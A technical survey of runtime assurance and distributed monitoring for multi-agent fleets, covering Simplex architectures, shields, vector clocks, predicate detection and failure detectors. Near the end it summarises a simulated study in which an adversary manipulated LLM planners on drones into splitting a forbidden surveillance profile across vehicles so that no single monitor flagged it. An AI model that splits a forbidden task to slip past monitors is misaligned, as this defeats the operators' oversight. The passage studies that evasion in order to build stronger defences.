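In the main simulation, 15 agents moved as a flock. Their main controller used Craig Reynolds's flocking rules, which steer agents to stay together, match velocities and avoid crowding, but do not guarantee that they won't collide. With Distributed Simplex, no agents collided in 100 runs, and the baseline controllers were used only 3.44% of the time. When the baseline controllers were used all the time, the agents stayed safe but the flock broke up.

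In *Collision-Free 3D Flocking Using the Distributed Simplex Architecture*, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues simulated eight agents flying past three obstacles. The agents avoided all collisions and spent 7.8% of the time under baseline control. Two further simulations tested eight robots on crossing routes and the voltages in a small power grid. The grid result is weaker evidence about group failures because each voltage limit applies to a single node.

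An agent must be able to see others early enough to stop. If $v$ is the top speed, $a$ the maximum braking and $s$ the required gap, the sensing range $r$ must satisfy

$$r > 2v\eta + \frac{v^2}{a} + s.$$

The 15-agent simulation needed a range of more than 3.75 units and used 4. The 3D study also used 4, but its formula assumed that only one of two approaching agents was moving. With that study's longer time step, the formula above requires 4.25. The 3D simulation had no collisions, but the study's safety proof does not cover two agents that meet head-on at top speed.

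Neither paper models or simulates late data. In the two-robot example, a position report that is 0.1 seconds old makes the gap look 0.2 metres wider, so a module that should reject a command at any gap below 3.2 metres could accept it at a true gap of 3 metres. Having no data on a neighbour is worse, because an agent applies no constraint for a robot it cannot see.

### When safety depends on the neighbours

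Baseline control keeps each agent safe only if its neighbours also act to avoid a collision. Suppose the two robots are 3 metres apart when both modules switch to baseline control. If both robots brake, they stop 2.2 metres apart. If the second robot's brakes fail and it keeps driving at 2 metres per second, the gap has shrunk to 1.8 metres by the time the first robot stops.

Agents can also collide when all of them work correctly. Each neighbour restricts what an agent may do, and in a crowd these restrictions can rule out every command. This happened when the flock grew from 15 agents to 30. Collisions occurred in 27 of 100 runs, although only about 0.02% of the states under baseline control left an agent with no permitted command.

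The remedy was to switch earlier, as soon as an agent's set of permitted commands became small. With a moderate threshold, one run in 100 had a collision, and with a higher threshold none did. The share of time under baseline control rose from 4.8% to 9.4%. These are simulation results, and nobody has proved that this rule always leaves the agents a permitted command.

*Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs, 2023) compares central and decentralised assurance in simulations where five small spacecraft inspect a larger one. A safety filter based on barrier functions adjusts their commands to keep them from colliding, flying too fast or pointing a sensor at the Sun. The central version has one filter with access to every spacecraft's state and command. In the decentralised version, each spacecraft has its own filter, with access to all the states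 but not to the other spacecraft's commands.

Both versions ran from the same 2,000 random starting positions, for 500 seconds each. With the central filter, no spacecraft broke a rule in any run. The decentralised filters failed in 181 runs (9.05%), where failure meant that a spacecraft broke a rule or a filter could find no safe command. The main controllers gave no commands in these runs, so the comparison does not show how well either version handles unsafe commands from a main controller. Each version also ran once with an aggressive controller, and neither failed.

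All 181 failures involved the rule that a spacecraft's sensor must not face the Sun when it turns towards another spacecraft. The filters relied on each spacecraft being able to accelerate as hard as possible to obey this rule, but a spacecraft with several conflicting rules may not be able to. Its neighbours had no information about the conflict and did not adjust, whereas the central filter could change all the commands together.

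Dunlap and colleagues suggest making the filters respond differently as a spacecraft approaches the forbidden zone, or relaxing the Sun rule when necessary. They tested only removing the rule, and the decentralised filters then succeeded in all 2,000 runs. That confirms the cause, but removing the rule is a poor fix if the spacecraft need to point their sensors at each other.

The spacecraft had complete and current information about each other's states, so fresher reports would not have prevented these failures. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes a related difficulty. A central supervisor can use its observations and the commands actually given to work out which histories are possible. When there are several supervisors, each one generally cannot do this, because what it can infer also depends on what the others would have done in situations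 it never sees.

An agent can avoid relying on its neighbours by assuming that they will do the worst thing possible. *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) proves that if one agent finds a command that satisfies the fleet's safety condition under this assumption, the condition holds for the whole fleet. But there may be no such command even when a central filter could find a safe joint action. For example, the two robots 3 metres apart can stop safely if both brake, but neither can guarantee safety alone.

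Agents could instead work out their commands together. *Distributed Safety-Critical Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Communication Topologies* (2026) proves that a controller with information about the whole fleet is safe. The paper then divides the computation among the agents so that each exchanges information only with its neighbours. Distributed Simplex avoids such exchanges by splitting each condition in half, but this forbids some safe joint actions.

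### Shields and contracts

A shield is software that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, often while an agent is still learning. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. If each agent's shield must ensure safety whatever the other agent does, both agents must always choose 0. This rules out two safe combinations, one of which may be the best for the team.

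*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) recovers such combinations by giving each agent an obligation. If agent 2 must always choose 0, agent 1 may choose 1. A contract is a set of obligations, one for each agent.

Agents that rely on each other's obligations could produce a circular argument, in which A is safe because B is and B is safe because A is. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) avoids this by putting the agents in order and letting each rely only on those before it. They settle who does what beforehand and need no communication at runtime. Adalat and colleagues allow circular reliance but check the whole contract at once:

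1. Confirm that the obligations together imply the fleet's safety rule.
2. List all the states in which no agent has broken its obligation.
3. Delete any state where the agents cannot be given separate lists of allowed actions such that every combination leads to a state still on the list.
4. Repeat until there is nothing left to delete. The contract is valid if the starting state remains.

They prove that if the fleet starts in that state and every agent picks from its own list, all the obligations hold and the fleet obeys its safety rule. The check covers every combination of allowed actions before any agent relies on another, so the argument is not circular.

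In one of the six test environments, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third runs through. If a shield has to allow for the holders leaving, it must keep the runner out of the doorways. Under a contract, the holders must stay until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can go through. For three of the environments, including this one, no set of independent shields could enforce the chosen safety rule. In the environments where ordinary independent shields worked, agents earned higher rewards with contracts.

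The proof requires each agent to work out its allowed actions from the contract and its own observations. The guarantee no longer applies if those actions depend on a report that is late or lost, or if a holder breaks down and leaves its plate. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) deals with missing information more directly. Its agents cannot communicate, so each shield tracks all the joint situations that fit what its agent has observed and derives the possible sets of safe actions from them.

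Computing a shield in advance for every possible situation quickly becomes impractical. Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues instead compute changes only when the agents' planned paths conflict (*Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, 2019). Agents close enough to communicate, directly or through others, form a group and share their next few moves. When two paths conflict, the agent with lower priority looks for a way round. If there is none, it can force other agents to move one step out of the way, but never the agent with the highest priority. An agent drops in priority when it reaches its goal, so every agent eventually has the highest priority.

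The paper proves that the resulting paths are safe and that every agent reaches its goal after a bounded delay. The bound is loose, at $n^2\ell$ steps for $n$ agents that share $\ell$ moves, or 7,500 steps for 50 agents sharing three moves each. In tests with 50 agents on a 50-by-50 grid, each agent needed a few seconds to compute a new path. A central shield computed in advance was already impractical with more than four agents on a 5-by-5 grid.

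Raju and colleagues assume that each agent in a group knows the others' next moves, and they do not test what happens when messages are late or lost. If an agent's next moves don't reach the others, a cell it is about to enter can look free. The method also works only for rules that hold for the whole fleet whenever they hold within every group, so it suits avoiding collisions but not enforcing a budget shared by agents in different groups.

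Conditions can also change after a check. In *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, Belter and Głąbowski (2026) review mobile phone networks where separate AI controllers manage radio, computing and energy use. They find no unified way to keep the controllers' decisions compatible when several controllers change the same network. They propose recording the assumptions behind each decision and rechecking the decision when an assumption changes, but they have not yet tested this experimentally.

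### Keeping a checked backup plan

Proving a baseline controller safe for every situation is difficult, particularly for a fleet. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid the need for such a proof by checking one specific plan at a time. At each step:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller adds a sequence of further commands that should bring the fleet to safety.
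3. The decision module simulates the whole plan. It accepts the plan only if the fleet stays safe throughout, and also afterwards if the agents repeat the last command for ever.
4. If it accepts the plan, it stores the plan and carries out the first command. Otherwise, it carries out the next command from the last plan it accepted.

If the fleet starts with a safe plan and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one, the fleet stays safe however badly both controllers behave, because it always has the rest of a checked plan to follow. It also follows this stored plan if a controller crashes or the check takes too long. A second theorem gives three conditions for the main controller to keep full control: its commands must always leave a safe way out, the baseline controller must find one whenever it exists, and the decision module must accept every safe plan.

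The main case study simulated groups of F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle at 807 feet per second. The main controller flew each aircraft straight across. The baseline controller used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that engineers have mostly analysed with only two aircraft. In the initial backup plan, every aircraft flew in circles. The decision module required aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

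With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four, both methods were safe, but the networks sent the aircraft on much larger detours, keeping them at least 5,342 feet apart, compared with 1,600 feet under Black-Box Simplex. With fifteen, the networks caused a collision. Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart, and they crossed in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

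The checks may be too slow for a real fleet. The laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that rate, simulating a minute of flight for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, but the system chooses new commands every two seconds. The aircraft would remain safe because they could follow their stored plan, but they might keep circling unless the checks ran in parallel or on faster hardware.

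The method's decision module also has to bring together every agent's current state, an accurate model of how they all move, and a plan containing every agent's commands. In a second case study, with mobile robots, a single program also planned the whole group's movements. Mehmood and colleagues show that the decision module can allow for sensor error within known limits by checking every state the robots might be in. For seven robots, this took about 1.5 milliseconds.

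They do not test communication failures. If a report is missing, the module can reject the new plan and let the agents continue with the old one. Mistaking an old report for a current one is more dangerous, because the module may accept an unsafe plan. If a new plan reaches only some agents, the fleet follows an unchecked mixture of the old and new plans.

Such mixtures can be useful if the decision module checks them first. In the original method, a danger to two robots makes the whole fleet fall back on its stored plan. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, by Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, describes a method that starts with the new plan and returns one robot at a time to the stored plan, checking the mixture after each change. At worst, all the robots end up on the stored plan, which is known to be safe. The table gives the average share of robots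 that reached or nearly reached their targets on the far side of a circle, over 20 runs.

| Robots | Whole fleet falls back | Only some robots fall back |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 100% |
| 12 | 8% | 99% |
| 13 | 0% | 94% |
| 14 | 0% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 80% |
| 16 | 0% | 59% |

When the whole fleet fell back, the robots repeatedly moved out of the circle, tried again and had to retreat. Mixing the plans let some robots continue while others gave way, but required up to one extra check per robot.

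### Sharing the states an agent might reach

Some methods account for communication delay from the start. *Safe Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Minimal Communication* (2025) assigns a fixed worst-case delay to each communication link and designs every agent's controller to work with data that old. Like Robust MADER, it requires a known upper bound on the delay.

In *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues instead give each message an expiry time, as Phillips and colleagues do for the boxes their drones broadcast. Every 200 milliseconds, each drone computes and broadcasts a time-stamped set of the states it might reach in the next two seconds. A drone that receives a set finds the smallest distance between that set and its own. If the distance exceeds the required gap, the drone can rule out a collision until one of the sets expires.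 Otherwise, it cannot determine whether the two will collide, because the closest points may belong to paths that neither drone takes.

The receiver must also allow for differences between clocks. If drone $j$ starts its computation at time $t_j$ and the set covers $T$ seconds, drone $i$ may use it at time $t$ on its own clock only if

$$t < t_j + T - \delta_i - \delta_j,$$

where $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ are the largest errors of the two clocks. In a test with eight drones, the clock errors were at most 3 milliseconds, so each set expired 6 milliseconds early. In one exchange, a drone learned that it would not collide with a particular neighbour for the next 1.645 seconds. Computing, sending and checking the sets took less than 30 milliseconds of each 200-millisecond cycle.

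As with the boxes, a short delay or a few lost messages do little harm. About nine messages in a row would have to be lost before a receiver had no valid set from a neighbour. But for a rule that involves the whole fleet, a drone needs a valid set from every other drone, so one silent drone makes the verdict unknown.

Tran and colleagues prove that a verdict of no collision is correct if the sets contain every path the drones can take. But their algorithm computes each two-second set for a single fixed command, while the drones choose a new command every 200 milliseconds. A drone that changes course could therefore leave a set that its neighbours still treat as valid. The drone could prevent this by staying within the last set it sent until that set expires. It could instead broadcast a larger set that covers all its possible commands, but this would produce more unknown verdicts.

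The method gives verdicts but doesn't intervene. Tran and colleagues suggest connecting it to a Simplex decision module, which could switch to a safe controller when the method can no longer rule out a collision. The method also requires closely synchronised clocks. If each clock could be wrong by a second, every two-second set would count as expired as soon as the sender began computing it.

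## Monitoring agents that share no clock

The drones that exchanged expiring sets of reachable states kept their clocks within 3 milliseconds of the correct time. Software agents on different companies' servers may not have synchronized clocks. A monitor can then receive a complete log from every agent and still not know what state the fleet was in at any given moment, because each log shows the order of one agent's events but not when they happened relative to another agent's.

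### Ordering events by messages

Messages supply part of the missing order, because no agent can receive a message before another has sent it. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, built a definition on this. Event $a$ happened before event $b$, or $a \to b$, in three cases:

- Both belong to the same agent, and $a$ comes first in its log.
- $a$ is the sending of a message and $b$ is its receipt.
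- A chain of such steps leads from $a$ to $b$.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other, meaning that neither could have influenced the other. They may still be an hour apart.

Suppose the two agents that must not write to their shared file at the same time each log three events:

| Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|
| $a_1$: starts writing | $b_1$: starts writing |
| $a_2$: sends B a message | $b_2$: receives A's message |
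| $a_3$: stops writing | $b_3$: stops writing |

The message proves that A started before B stopped. The agents broke the rule unless A stopped before B started, and the logs do not show whether it did.

Lamport also describes logical clocks, which count events instead of measuring time. Each agent numbers its events and attaches the current number to every message. An agent that receives a message moves its own counter past the attached number. A's events get the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and B's get 1, 3 and 4. If one event happened before another, it has the lower number, but a lower number does not prove that an event happened first. B's start has number 1 and A's stop has number 3, although A may have stopped before B started. A monitor that sorted the events by these numbers would therefore report an overlap that may not have happened.

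A vector clock solves this by keeping one counter for each agent. An event's vector gives the number of A's events and the number of B's events that could have influenced it, including the event itself. A's events have the vectors (1,0), (2,0) and (3,0). B's have (0,1), (2,2) and (2,3), where the last two start with 2 because B learns of A's first two events from A's message. One event happened before another exactly when its vector is no larger in any position and the two vectors differ. The vectors for A's stop, (3,0), and B's start, (0,1), are each larger in one position, so the two events are concurrent.

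### The possible global states

A cut splits each agent's log into an earlier and a later part. The cut is consistent if every message received in an earlier part was also sent in an earlier part. The consistent cuts are the global states the fleet could have passed through.

Cooper and Marzullo (1991), in *Consistent Detection of Global Predicates*, give a test for consistency that uses vector clocks. No agent's latest event may reflect more of another agent's events than the cut includes. The cut just after $a_1$ and $b_2$ fails, because $b_2$ reflects two of A's events and the cut includes only one. The example has 16 cuts, of which 12 are consistent:

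| | B has not started | B has started | B has received the message | B has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A has not started** | safe | safe | impossible | impossible |
| **A has started** | safe | violation | impossible | impossible |
| **A has sent the message** | safe | violation | violation | safe |
| **A has stopped** | safe | safe | safe | safe |

The real run began in the top left cell and moved one cell down or to the right with each event until it reached the bottom right. Ten routes avoid the impossible cells. Nine of them pass through a violation, and in the tenth, A finishes before B starts. The routes need not be equally likely, so these counts don't imply a 90% chance of a violation. If the agents nearly always take turns, most runs follow the tenth route.

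### "Possibly" and "definitely"

Cooper and Marzullo define two ways in which a condition $\Phi$ can hold when the order of events is uncertain:

- **Possibly $\Phi$:** in at least one run that fits the logs, $\Phi$ is true at some point.
- **Definitely $\Phi$:** in every run that fits the logs, $\Phi$ is true at some point.

Let $\Phi$ be "both agents are writing". In the example, $\Phi$ possibly held but did not definitely hold. If B had also sent a message after starting, and A had received it before stopping, each agent would have started before the other stopped. The two periods of writing would then overlap in every ordering, so the violation would be definite.

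To check "possibly", a monitor works through the global states in order of how many events have occurred, until it finds one where $\Phi$ is true. To check "definitely", it keeps only the states that a run can reach without $\Phi$ ever being true. If no such state remains at some stage, $\Phi$ has been true at some point in every run. In the example, one state always remains.

A monitor's verdict is therefore violation if the violation definitely held, unknown if it only possibly held, and no violation otherwise.

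A safety monitor should act on "possibly", because waiting for "definitely" would mean ignoring every overlap that the messages don't prove. Cooper and Marzullo argue that if a program possibly reached an erroneous state, it almost certainly has a bug, even if this run avoided that state. A working lock, for example, would make B wait for a message that A had finished, which would put A's stop before B's start and remove every violation from the table. If a violation remains, no logged message prevented it, and the agents may have avoided it only by luck.

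The argument fails when agents coordinate in ways the logs do not show. If A writes only in even minutes and B only in odd ones, the design may be sound, but a monitor without clocks will find a possible violation every day. It makes sense to respond to "possibly" with a minor intervention, such as pausing B and checking the file, and to keep drastic measures for "definitely".

Both answers concern the past, so the overlap may have ended before the monitor reports it. Cooper and Marzullo offer a third version, "currently", which detects the condition while it still holds. An agent must notify the monitor and pause before any event that could end the condition, in this case before it stops writing. The monitor then reads all the messages sent so far, checks the condition and releases the agent. This takes little computation, but the pause prolongs the bad state and does not prevent agents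 from entering it.

To prevent the overlap, each agent must wait its turn to write. Lamport shows how agents can do this without a central lock or a shared clock. An agent that wants to write sends a numbered request to all the others. It starts only when its request comes before every other request it knows of and it has received a later-numbered message from every other agent. A fixed ranking of the agents breaks ties. However, if one agent stops answering, it blocks the whole fleet.

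### Snapshots

Instead of comparing orderings, a monitor can ask the fleet for a single consistent global state. The algorithm by Chandy and Lamport does this with special messages called markers:

1. One agent records its own state and sends a marker to each agent it can message, before sending anything else.
2. An agent that receives a marker for the first time records its own state and sends out markers in the same way.
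3. On each incoming channel, an agent also records any messages that arrive after it recorded its state but before the marker. These messages were in transit.

The markers prevent double counting. Suppose A may spend $60 and B may spend $40, and A transfers $20 of its allowance to B. Without markers, a monitor could record A before the transfer and B after it, and find a total of $120. With markers, if A records its state before the transfer, its marker reaches B before the transfer does, and B records $40. If A records its state after the transfer, the $20 is recorded either in B's state or as in transit. The total is $100 either way, provided that channels deliver every message in the order sent.

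The state that a snapshot records may never have occurred, but Chandy and Lamport prove that the fleet could have passed through it on the way from its true state at the start of the snapshot to its true state at the end. A snapshot can therefore be used to detect properties that stay true once they become true, such as deadlock. If the snapshot shows a deadlock, the fleet is deadlocked when the snapshot ends. If it shows no deadlock, there was none when the snapshot began, but one may have formed since. The same holds for overspending, as long as there are no refunds.

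Snapshots can miss brief violations such as overlapping writes. A monitor that took an instantaneous snapshot every ten seconds would catch a one-second overlap only one time in ten. *Global Predicate Detection* (Kshemkalyani and Singhal, 2008) also warns of the opposite error, in which the monitor finds a condition true in a state that never occurred. The agents cannot keep a permanent record of each violation, because neither agent knows that one happened. They can record when they started and stopped writing, but then the monitor again has to work out the order of those events.

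### The cost of checking every ordering

Cooper and Marzullo's method takes time proportional to the number of global states, which can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents that each log 100 events and exchange no messages have $101^{10}$ possible global states, or about $10^{20}$. Agents can reduce this number by reporting only events that could change the answer.

No efficient method is likely to work for every condition. Chase and Garg (1995), in *On Techniques and their Limitations for the Global Predicate Detection Problem*, prove that deciding whether an arbitrary condition was possibly true is NP-complete. To see why, suppose each agent has a single event, which switches its own variable from false to true, and the agents send no messages. Every combination of values is then a possible global state, so asking whether a formula was possibly true is the same as asking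 whether any combination of values makes it true. This is Boolean satisfiability, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

Conjunctions of local conditions, such as "A is writing and B is writing and C is writing", are much easier to check. The monitor starts with the first period of writing in each agent's log. If one agent's period ended before another's began, it cannot overlap that period or any later one from the other agent, so the monitor discards it and takes the next period from the same log. This continues until there is nothing to discard, which means the agents were possibly all writing at once, or until one agent runs out of periods, which means they were not. For $n$ agents with $k$ events each, the work grows roughly as $n^2k$, or about 10,000 steps for the ten agents above. Stoller, Unnikrishnan and Liu (2000) credit Garg and Waldecker with efficient algorithms for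 both "possibly" and "definitely" on restricted conditions like these, and present a search method that handles more kinds of condition.

Rules about pairs of agents also take little computation to check, even in a large fleet. If two agents' states are consistent with each other, some possible global state of the fleet contains both, so the monitor can check each pair of agents separately. Ten drones that each log 100 changes of position form 45 pairs, each with at most $101^2$ combinations of positions, so the monitor could check a minimum distance between drones with about 460,000 comparisons.

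### Clocks with a known error

Real clocks rule out many of the possible orderings if their error has a known limit. Suppose A's clock reads 100, 200 and 300 milliseconds at its three events, and B's reads 340, 400 and 500. If each clock is within $\varepsilon$ of the true time, two events must have happened in the order their readings show if those readings differ by more than $2\varepsilon$.

| Largest error of each clock | Orderings left | Orderings with a violation |
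|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 10 | 9 |
| 60 ms | 3 | 2 |
| 25 ms | 2 | 1 |
| 10 ms | 1 | 0 |

The readings for A's stop and B's start are 40 milliseconds apart, and the error is at most 10 milliseconds, so A must have stopped first. The same bound can also prove a violation. If B's clock had read 260 when B started, the agents would definitely have overlapped.

Stoller's *Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks* defines "possibly" and "definitely" using timestamps from clocks with an assumed error bound, and adds a third version for conditions that definitely held at one specific instant. Under reasonable assumptions, checking these versions takes less computation than checking those based on happened-before. Clocks also reveal coordination without messages, such as agents writing in alternate minutes. But if a clock drifts beyond the assumed bound, the monitor may rule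 out the order in which events actually occurred and wrongly report that there was no violation.

*Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock* (Koll and Abbas, 2026) applies a clock bound to signals that vary continuously, such as a robot's speed. The monitor looks for every combination of local times at which a condition could have held. If the condition describes a violation, this checks whether the violation "possibly" occurred. To save time, the software encloses irregular sets of these times in simple boxes, which can add false alarms but cannot hide a possible violation.

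They tested it on a laptop processor, using artificial six-second signals that crossed zero about ten times a second and clocks that could be off by 50 milliseconds. The table shows how many agents the monitor could handle while still processing six seconds of data in under six seconds.

| Condition | Agents |
|---|---|
| All the signals are non-negative at the same moment | 57 |
| The first agent's signal stays non-negative until, within three seconds, a six-second period begins in which at least one other signal is always non-negative | 9 |
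| One to two seconds from now, a three-second period begins in which at least one signal is always non-negative | 6 |

The time needed also depends heavily on the data. With 63 agents, the first condition took 95 seconds for one set of signals and 0.2 seconds for another. With four agents, the monitor kept up with clock errors of 0.16 to 6 seconds, depending on the condition.

A monitor that processes data as fast as it arrives can still reach a verdict too late. This one starts only when a recording is complete, so if it takes almost six seconds to check a six-second recording, an event at the start will be almost 12 seconds old by the time of the verdict. That delay would be acceptable for monitoring a daily budget, but not for two drones on a collision course.

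The monitor also accepts only some rules. Each basic condition concerns one agent's signal, so a designer cannot directly state a minimum distance between two robots, though dividing the floor into zones might approximate it. The designer also cannot join any two timed rules with "and". One rule might be satisfiable only if A's clock was ahead and the other only if it was behind, so either could hold but not both. Koll and Abbas exclude such combinations because tracking every clock history that satisfies each part would quickly require too much computation.

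*Stream-based Decentralized Runtime Verification* (2023) divides the work among several monitors. Each monitor sees some of the events, and the monitors' clocks may also disagree by a bounded amount. The paper assumes that the monitors are reliable and that the network neither loses nor alters messages.

### Splitting a rule among monitors

*Decentralised LTL monitoring* (Bauer and Falcone, 2011) shows how local monitors can check a group property without sending every event to a central point. LTL, or linear temporal logic, is a formal language for rules about time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". One example in the paper is a car that warns of an unfastened seat belt once it reaches a certain speed. If every seat sensor constantly reported to a central monitor, the traffic could slow more important messages on the car's network.

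Each monitor starts with the whole rule and, at every time step, rewrites it as whatever remains to be checked. If part of the rule depends on something the monitor cannot observe, the monitor turns that part into a query about the past and sends it to a monitor that can answer it. For the shared file, if A is writing at step 5, its monitor sends B's monitor a query about whether B was writing at step 5. If A is not writing, its monitor can rule out a violation at that step without a query. A query may pass through several monitors, but with $n$ monitors the verdict comes at most $n$ steps late, and each monitor only has to store its last $n$ events.

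Bauer and Falcone simulated three components and compared local monitors with a central monitor that received every event. The local monitors sent 24% to 28% as many messages as the central setup on random rules, and 4% to 22% as many on rules built from common patterns. In both tests, their verdicts came on average a quarter to two-thirds of a step later than the central monitor's.

However, the method requires a shared clock. All components must move in step, and a message sent at one step must arrive by the next. Without common steps, "step 5" has no clear meaning for B's monitor, so the monitor cannot check whether B was writing then.

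### Monitors that may crash

*On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring* (Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers, 2014) studies monitors that share no clock and may crash. Each monitor writes what it has observed to a shared memory, reads what the others have written so far, and gives an opinion. It cannot wait for a monitor that has not responded, because that monitor may have crashed. A fixed rule then turns the set of opinions into a joint verdict.

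If monitors can give only two opinions, such as "correct" and "incorrect", there may be no rule that always gives the right verdict. Leader election is an example. All participating agents must name the same leader, who must also be participating. Suppose agent 1 names agent 2. If nobody else takes part, the election is incorrect because the leader is absent. If agent 2 joins and names itself, the election becomes correct. If agent 3 then joins and names itself, the election becomes incorrect again because the agents no longer agree.

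Three opinions are enough to monitor a leader election. A monitor outputs red if it has seen two agents name different leaders. If all the agents it has seen name the same leader, it outputs green if it has seen that leader and orange if not. The election is correct exactly when at least one monitor outputs green and none outputs red, so green outweighs orange and red outweighs both. Fraigniaud and colleagues prove that no scheme with two opinions works. Roughly, each new agent can reverse the right answer, but slower monitors cannot retract the opinions of faster ones, so a later opinion must be able to outweigh the earlier ones.

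For every $k$ up to the number of monitors, some rule with alternation number $k$ (roughly, how many times new information can reverse the answer) needs at least $k$ opinions.

Monitors need only two possible opinions to check a rule when new information can reveal a violation but never clear one. For a budget without refunds, each monitor can add up the purchases it has read and report a violation if they exceed the limit. Every monitor writes before it reads, so the last one to read sees all the purchases and will notice any overspending. More opinions are useful when later information can clear an agent, as when a payment looks unauthorised until another monitor reports the approval.

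*Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification* (Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues) extends the result to LTL rules about whole sequences of events. In one of its examples, every request needs an acknowledgement, and no acknowledgement may come before its request. A single monitor can check one such pair with four verdicts: satisfied, violated, presumably satisfied and presumably violated. Two monitors that may crash need more than four to check two pairs. A monitor that has seen only an acknowledgement should not report a violation, because the other monitor may have seen the request. Some rules with alternation number $k$ need at least $k+1$ verdicts, and $2\lceil k/2\rceil+4$ are enough for any rule with that alternation number.

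If message delay and each monitor's speed had known bounds, the monitors could exchange reports for a fixed time, treat any monitor that sent nothing as crashed, and agree on a single verdict.

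## Telling missing evidence from good news

Without known limits on message delay and agent speed, a monitor that receives nothing from an agent cannot tell whether the agent has stopped, is running slowly or has nothing to report. Suppose nine of the ten purchasing agents report a combined $95 for the day and the tenth has sent nothing. It may have been idle, or it may have spent $12 and the network lost its report. A monitor that only adds up the reports it holds will find no violation in either case. In the second case the fleet has spent $107, so the monitor has given a false all-clear, meaning it found no violation when one had occurred.

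### Failure detectors and timeouts

A failure detector is a program that lists the agents it suspects of having crashed. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg judge detectors by two properties. Completeness means the detector eventually suspects every agent that has crashed, and accuracy limits its suspicion of agents that are still running. A detector can easily achieve either property alone, completeness by suspecting every agent or accuracy by suspecting none.

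A detector can be useful even if it never stops making mistakes. Chandra and Toueg show that agents can use one to agree on a decision if most agents keep working and the detector eventually stops suspecting at least one of them. If the detector never does, the agents may never decide, but no two will decide differently. Monitors can follow the same principle, so that a mistaken suspicion leads to an unnecessary "unknown" rather than a false all-clear.

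Most failure detectors use timeouts. Each agent regularly sends a short message called a heartbeat, and the detector marks any agent whose heartbeat is overdue as a suspected failure. In the version that Chandra and Toueg outline, if the late heartbeat arrives, the detector removes the mark and lengthens that agent's timeout.

A short timeout detects crashed agents quickly but also mistakes more slow agents for crashed ones. Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, measure this trade-off by how long a detector takes to notice a crash, how often it makes mistakes and how long each mistake lasts. A detector that is wrong for one second in every four is right for the same share of the time as one that is wrong for four seconds in every sixteen. But it makes four times as many mistakes, which matters if each one stops a machine.

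In the usual design, the timer starts when a heartbeat arrives, so a slow final heartbeat postpones detection. In the worst case, detection takes the longest message delay plus the timeout. Chen and colleagues instead set the deadline for each heartbeat in advance. If an agent sends heartbeats every $\eta$ seconds and each has $\delta$ seconds to arrive, the detector notices a crash within

$$\eta + \delta$$

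seconds, however slow the network is. An agent that crashes just after sending a heartbeat would have sent the next one $\eta$ seconds later, and the detector begins to suspect it $\delta$ seconds after that. The basic version needs synchronised clocks, though a variant works without them.

A monitor needs more than a failure detector, because an agent can be running normally while the network loses its reports. If agents number their reports, the monitor can detect most losses, such as when report 7 arrives without report 6. But if an agent's last report is lost, no later number reveals the gap, so each agent must also regularly send the highest number it has used.

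### A verdict in two parts

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, July 2026) combined numbering and timeouts in a simulated intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) mission. Three drones and a ground vehicle each used a language model to plan their actions. Their orders were to observe two sectors, stay out of a restricted zone, and not assemble a complete profile of one facility without approval. An adversary manipulated the planners into splitting the profile among the four vehicles, and each collected one part.

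The mission produced three incidents. The vehicles completed the profile, their total radio emissions exceeded the fleet's limit, and one vehicle entered the restricted zone without authorisation. None of these incidents broke a rule that a single vehicle's monitor could check. For example, each vehicle transmitted at most 300 bytes, which was within its own limit.

Monitors worked at three levels. A monitor on each vehicle checked that vehicle's actions. A squad coordinator collected reports from nearby vehicles, numbered and timestamped each one, and saved it before passing it on. The mission monitor checked the rules for the whole fleet. It ran on its own clock, which ticked once a second, because a monitor that runs only when it receives a report would do nothing if all reports stopped.

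Every verdict paired a security value (violation, no violation or unknown) with a status for the evidence behind it:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Sound | The monitor can account for every report |
| Degraded | Stored reports are close to filling the available space, but none are lost yet |
| Incomplete | A report is missing or out of order |
| Unavailable | The clock is running, but an expected stream of reports has gone silent |

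A fleet verdict takes the worst status among the streams it depends on. If $c$ is that status, the monitor applies the rule

$$(\text{no violation}, c) \mapsto (\text{unknown}, c) \quad \text{whenever } c \text{ is worse than sound}.$$

A verdict of violation stands whatever the status.

In one test, a squad collected three parts of the profile and a second squad collected the fourth. When the network lost a report from the first squad, that squad's coordinator marked its summary as incomplete, and the mission monitor returned "unknown". A monitor that ignored the mark found only three parts and gave a false all-clear.

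### When the rule is sound

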